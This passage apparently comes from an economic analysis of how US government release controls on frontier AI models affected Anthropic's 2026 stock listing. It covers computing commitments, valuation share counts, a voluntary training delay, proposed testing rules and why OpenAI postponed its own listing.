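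The contracts that would replace this expensive computing are very large. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that the October filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A week later Anthropic put all its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments.

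A company with costs like these has to pay them whether or not the government lets it sell its newest model. If a delay reduces revenue by R, and the company saves v cents in costs for every dollar of sales it loses, its profit falls by:

R × (1 − v/100)

The table compares two imaginary developers that lose the same revenue. One rents most of its computing by the hour and saves 80 cents for each dollar of lost revenue. The other has committed to most of its computing years in advance and saves 15 cents.

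| Illustrative quarter | Computing by the hour | Computing under long contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Planned costs | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Planned profit | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue lost to a delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Costs saved | $1.6 billion | $300 million |
| Profit after the delay | $1.6 billion | $300 million |

The delay costs the first developer 20% of its profit and the second 85%. Anthropic resembles the second, since serving customers takes about 15 cents of each dollar it earns. If it has also booked that computing capacity in advance, it saves even less during the delay.

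Long contracts can still be the better choice. If they had cut the price of Anthropic's short-term computing by 30%, the company would have saved $1.5 billion in the third quarter alone, more than the extra $1.3 billion that the delay costs the committed developer in the table. Researchers can also use the computers during a delay to train or test the next model. Some contracts can be ended early. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, for example, have a 90-day notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

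Ninety days is also the delay Sharma thought a finance chief should model before a board approves a launch. Anthropic could survive that easily. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion before fees. If a 90-day delay cost it a fifth of its quarterly revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion, or about 1.3% of that total. A developer with similar commitments and no access to the stock market would have far less protection.

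### From $965 billion to $83 a share

Anthropic last raised money privately on May 28, two weeks before the June order, when it took in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In June the outlook for a listing seemed to get worse. Semafor argued that it was hard to float a company worth almost $1 trillion if one of its key products wasn't on the market. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune.

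The shutdown ended too soon to cause an obvious delay to Anthropic's listing. The company listed slightly earlier than FutureSearch's central estimate in June, which was around December. Companies that file confidentially must publish their prospectus at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors, and Anthropic started on November 10, exactly 15 days after publication. It might have published the prospectus earlier without the June dispute, but nothing in the later timetable suggests a delay.

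Investors' expectations for the price fell before the sale. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some had talked of a $2 trillion valuation a few weeks earlier. The company then set a range of $70 to $78 a share, during a sell-off in AI stocks and eight days after it reported slower growth. The sell-off and the slower growth explain the lower valuation better than release controls do, since officials are not known to have ordered any new restriction on a model in those weeks.

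Demand was stronger than the price range implied. On November 17, Anthropic still planned to sell 825 million shares within that range. The next day it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, 6% above the top of the range. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) noted that Anthropic did so despite worries about an AI bubble and the recent departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

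On November 19 Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17, 17% above it. The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% that day. The major American indexes fell to seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. The total was larger than the $81 billion first reported because the banks that handled the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Their investment is weak evidence of how they rated the political risk because, although they know the business well, they also supply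 it with chips or computing.

### Why the published valuations differ

Press reports gave Anthropic different valuations at the same share price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company at about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion.

The two valuations differ because they use different share counts. Dividing each by the share price gives about 18 billion shares for the larger valuation and about 13.4 billion for the smaller. The smaller count appears to cover existing shares. The larger is "fully diluted", which means it also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock awards or to holders of convertible notes.

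| Date and price | Value with about 13.4 billion shares | Value with about 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price of $83 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| November 19, opening price of $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| November 19, closing price of $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

Whether Anthropic's planned IPO valuation fell short of investors' expectations can depend on which share count is used. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) described the planned valuation as lower than the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that investors had reportedly discussed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the same price range at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, fully diluted. If the investors had also been using the fully diluted count, the range was at least as high as they expected.

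Private funding rounds normally value a company using its fully diluted share count, so the fairest comparison with May's $965 billion is the fully diluted value of $1.49 trillion at the offer price. About $118 billion of that was new cash from the share sales. Excluding that cash, investors valued the business at roughly $1.38 trillion, 43% more than in May, before the June order.

### Could the price have been higher?

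Release controls may have reduced Anthropic's value even though it rose 43%, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth without them. In an earlier illustration, a lasting risk of damaging orders reduced a developer's value by 11%. If Anthropic lost the same proportion, it would have been worth about $1.68 trillion without that risk, rather than the $1.49 trillion at which it listed. The listing price is equally consistent with no loss.

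Investors paid about as much for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in November as in May, if May's valuation is compared with second-quarter revenue. The $965 billion valuation in May was 21 times second-quarter revenue at a yearly rate, and the valuation at November's offer price was 22 times third-quarter revenue. This comparison does not show the "re-rating" that the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky predicted in June. May's valuation was 51 times first-quarter revenue, but that multiple is a poor baseline because investors already knew by late May that revenue was growing very fast. Slower growth would also justify a lower multiple, with or without government control.

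Comparing Anthropic with a similar company that faced no controls would be more convincing, but no such company exists. OpenAI has no public share price and had its own staged release. SpaceX develops frontier models and listed in June, but much of its value comes from rockets and satellites.

The first-day jump mostly reflects how Anthropic and its banks set the price. Companies often sell new shares for less than they expect them to fetch on the market, to ensure the whole offer sells and to reward investors for taking a risk. If Anthropic could have sold its shares in the offering at the first day's closing price, it would have received another $15.6 billion, almost 80 times the highest plausible estimate of its direct loss from the June shutdown.

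The jump also cannot serve as an event study of political risk, because that method requires a record of how a share normally moves with the market, and Anthropic's shares had never traded before. The government announced no new policy on frontier models that day for investors to react to. At most, the debut shows that political risk did not deter enough buyers to spoil the sale.

### A delay that investors seemed to like

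On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He wanted at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act in line with human intentions and values). He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

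Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares opened about 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57, or 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's fully diluted value rose by about $260 billion that day.

The gain does not prove that investors welcome delays, because other news may have moved the price. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares as a bet on its technical lead. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when the essay was already public. Investors may have needed time to digest its more than 4,000 words, or they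 may have been reacting to something else.

The shares were also unusually volatile. November 30 was their seventh day of trading, and they had already fallen 5% from their first closing price. Postponing all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks would lower its value by about 1.3%, according to the method used earlier for a one-month delay. An effect that small could not be detected in a 15.9% move, whatever caused the move.

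Investors also had reasons to think this delay would cost less than that. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale and its smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay that barely slows Anthropic's technical progress probably won't slow its earnings much either. Some investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of confidence, because a company that feared its rivals were about to overtake it would be less likely to wait.

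Amodei considered the delay substantial. He wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. An investor who accepted that reasoning might still have bought shares, hoping that better security would prevent a disaster or another government order.

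A delay a company chooses also differs from one a government imposes. Anthropic picked the date for the November delay, prepared for it and could shorten the delay if a rival pulled ahead. It presumably did not expect the delay to ruin the business, or it would not have chosen it. In June it had about 90 minutes' notice, lost products already on sale and did not know when it could sell them again. Investors could reasonably welcome the November delay and still fear a repeat of June.

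### The rules Amodei asked for

In the same essay, Amodei asked for controls much stricter than the voluntary ones in Trump's June order. He wanted companies to assess the risks of their models, including during internal training, and to accept mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations licensed by the government. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The government could also block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

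That power to block a release would mean pre-approval for the most capable models. It might harm Anthropic less than an improvised order, since a law could set published criteria and would apply to its American competitors. Anthropic also already does some of what Amodei proposed. In October it gave outside evaluators employee-like access. Rules that match a company's existing practices burden it less than its competitors, so his support is not neutral evidence that the rules would do little harm to the industry.

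Amodei's most unusual proposal was for a waiting period before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. This would not stop the developer from selling the model. It would slow the development of its successor, by an amount that depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the wait lasts W days and researchers work s times as fast with the new model as without it, the successor arrives later by:

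W × (1 − 1/s) days

| Illustrative speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The delay therefore grows as AI becomes more useful for research, which is when supporters of the wait would most want it. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. That estimate compares two years rather than two successive models, so the first row of the table may be closer to the effect of a single wait. If every American developer had to wait, they could all lose ground to Chinese developers, though not to each other.

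### What investors might expect from Congress

Binding rules became more likely in November, though far from certain. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and several of them have called for stronger oversight of frontier models. Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Until his term ends in January 2029, a law requiring testing would need either his agreement or many Republican votes. Those votes may exist, since the FRONTIER Act is bipartisan and large majorities of Republican voters told pollsters they favored government testing.

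Investors had some of this information when they bought at $83, because the election took place about two weeks before the sale. They knew less about what a new law would contain. If it replaced improvised orders with deadlines, published criteria and equal treatment, it could make developers more valuable, as the earlier calculation about settled rules showed. But a law that added compulsory tests and still let the Commerce Department issue another order like the one in June would raise developers' costs without reducing that risk.

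Congress may also take an interest in Anthropic as a listed company. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned Amodei in a letter that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. If regulators agreed, they might hesitate to order a sudden shutdown that could cause heavy losses for ordinary shareholders. They might also want earlier warning of any problem with a model, because bad news about one product could now move a large part of the stock market.

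### Why OpenAI waited

On June 25, reports appeared that OpenAI might postpone its listing until 2027. Sam Altman had told employees the day before about the government's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and SiliconANGLE put both stories in one headline. By November, OpenAI planned to list in 2027, according to Stan, who gave no reason.

The main evidence that release controls caused the delay is that the dates are close, and this evidence is weak. OpenAI probably did not decide within a day of the government's request to postpone one of the largest share sales in history, though it had known for weeks that it might have to stagger the release. The restriction lasted only 13 days, so it could explain a delay of six months or more only if OpenAI feared a series of such interventions.

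Anthropic had more reason for that fear but listed anyway. It had received a harsher order, it was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and a prominent official had just boasted of throwing it out of the building forever. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's computing commitments may have given it a stronger need for cash. Still, its listing makes it hard to argue that release controls alone kept a frontier developer off the stock market in 2026.

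Competition for investors' money is a more plausible reason. When Anthropic filed its draft on June 1, analysts warned that the market might not have room for two giant AI offerings at once. SpaceX then raised about $75 billion in its listing that month. With Anthropic also preparing to sell shares, OpenAI would have been the third company in half a year to ask investors for a very large sum. SpaceX's decline after its debut was also discouraging, with its market value falling from $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day to about $1.95 trillion by the time Anthropic listed.

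This explanation has since become less convincing. Investors gave Anthropic almost $120 billion in November, in a falling market, and Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so before selling shares himself. If he is right, a shortage of buyers was no longer a reason to wait by the end of the year, but OpenAI could not have listed at once because a prospectus takes months to prepare.

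Release policy may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to wait. By waiting, OpenAI could learn how investors priced Anthropic's political risks and whether the new Congress would pass a law on testing. It could also avoid selling shares during another dispute over a model. Because it waited, OpenAI still depends on private investors and lenders, while Anthropic can now raise money by selling more shares whenever the market allows.
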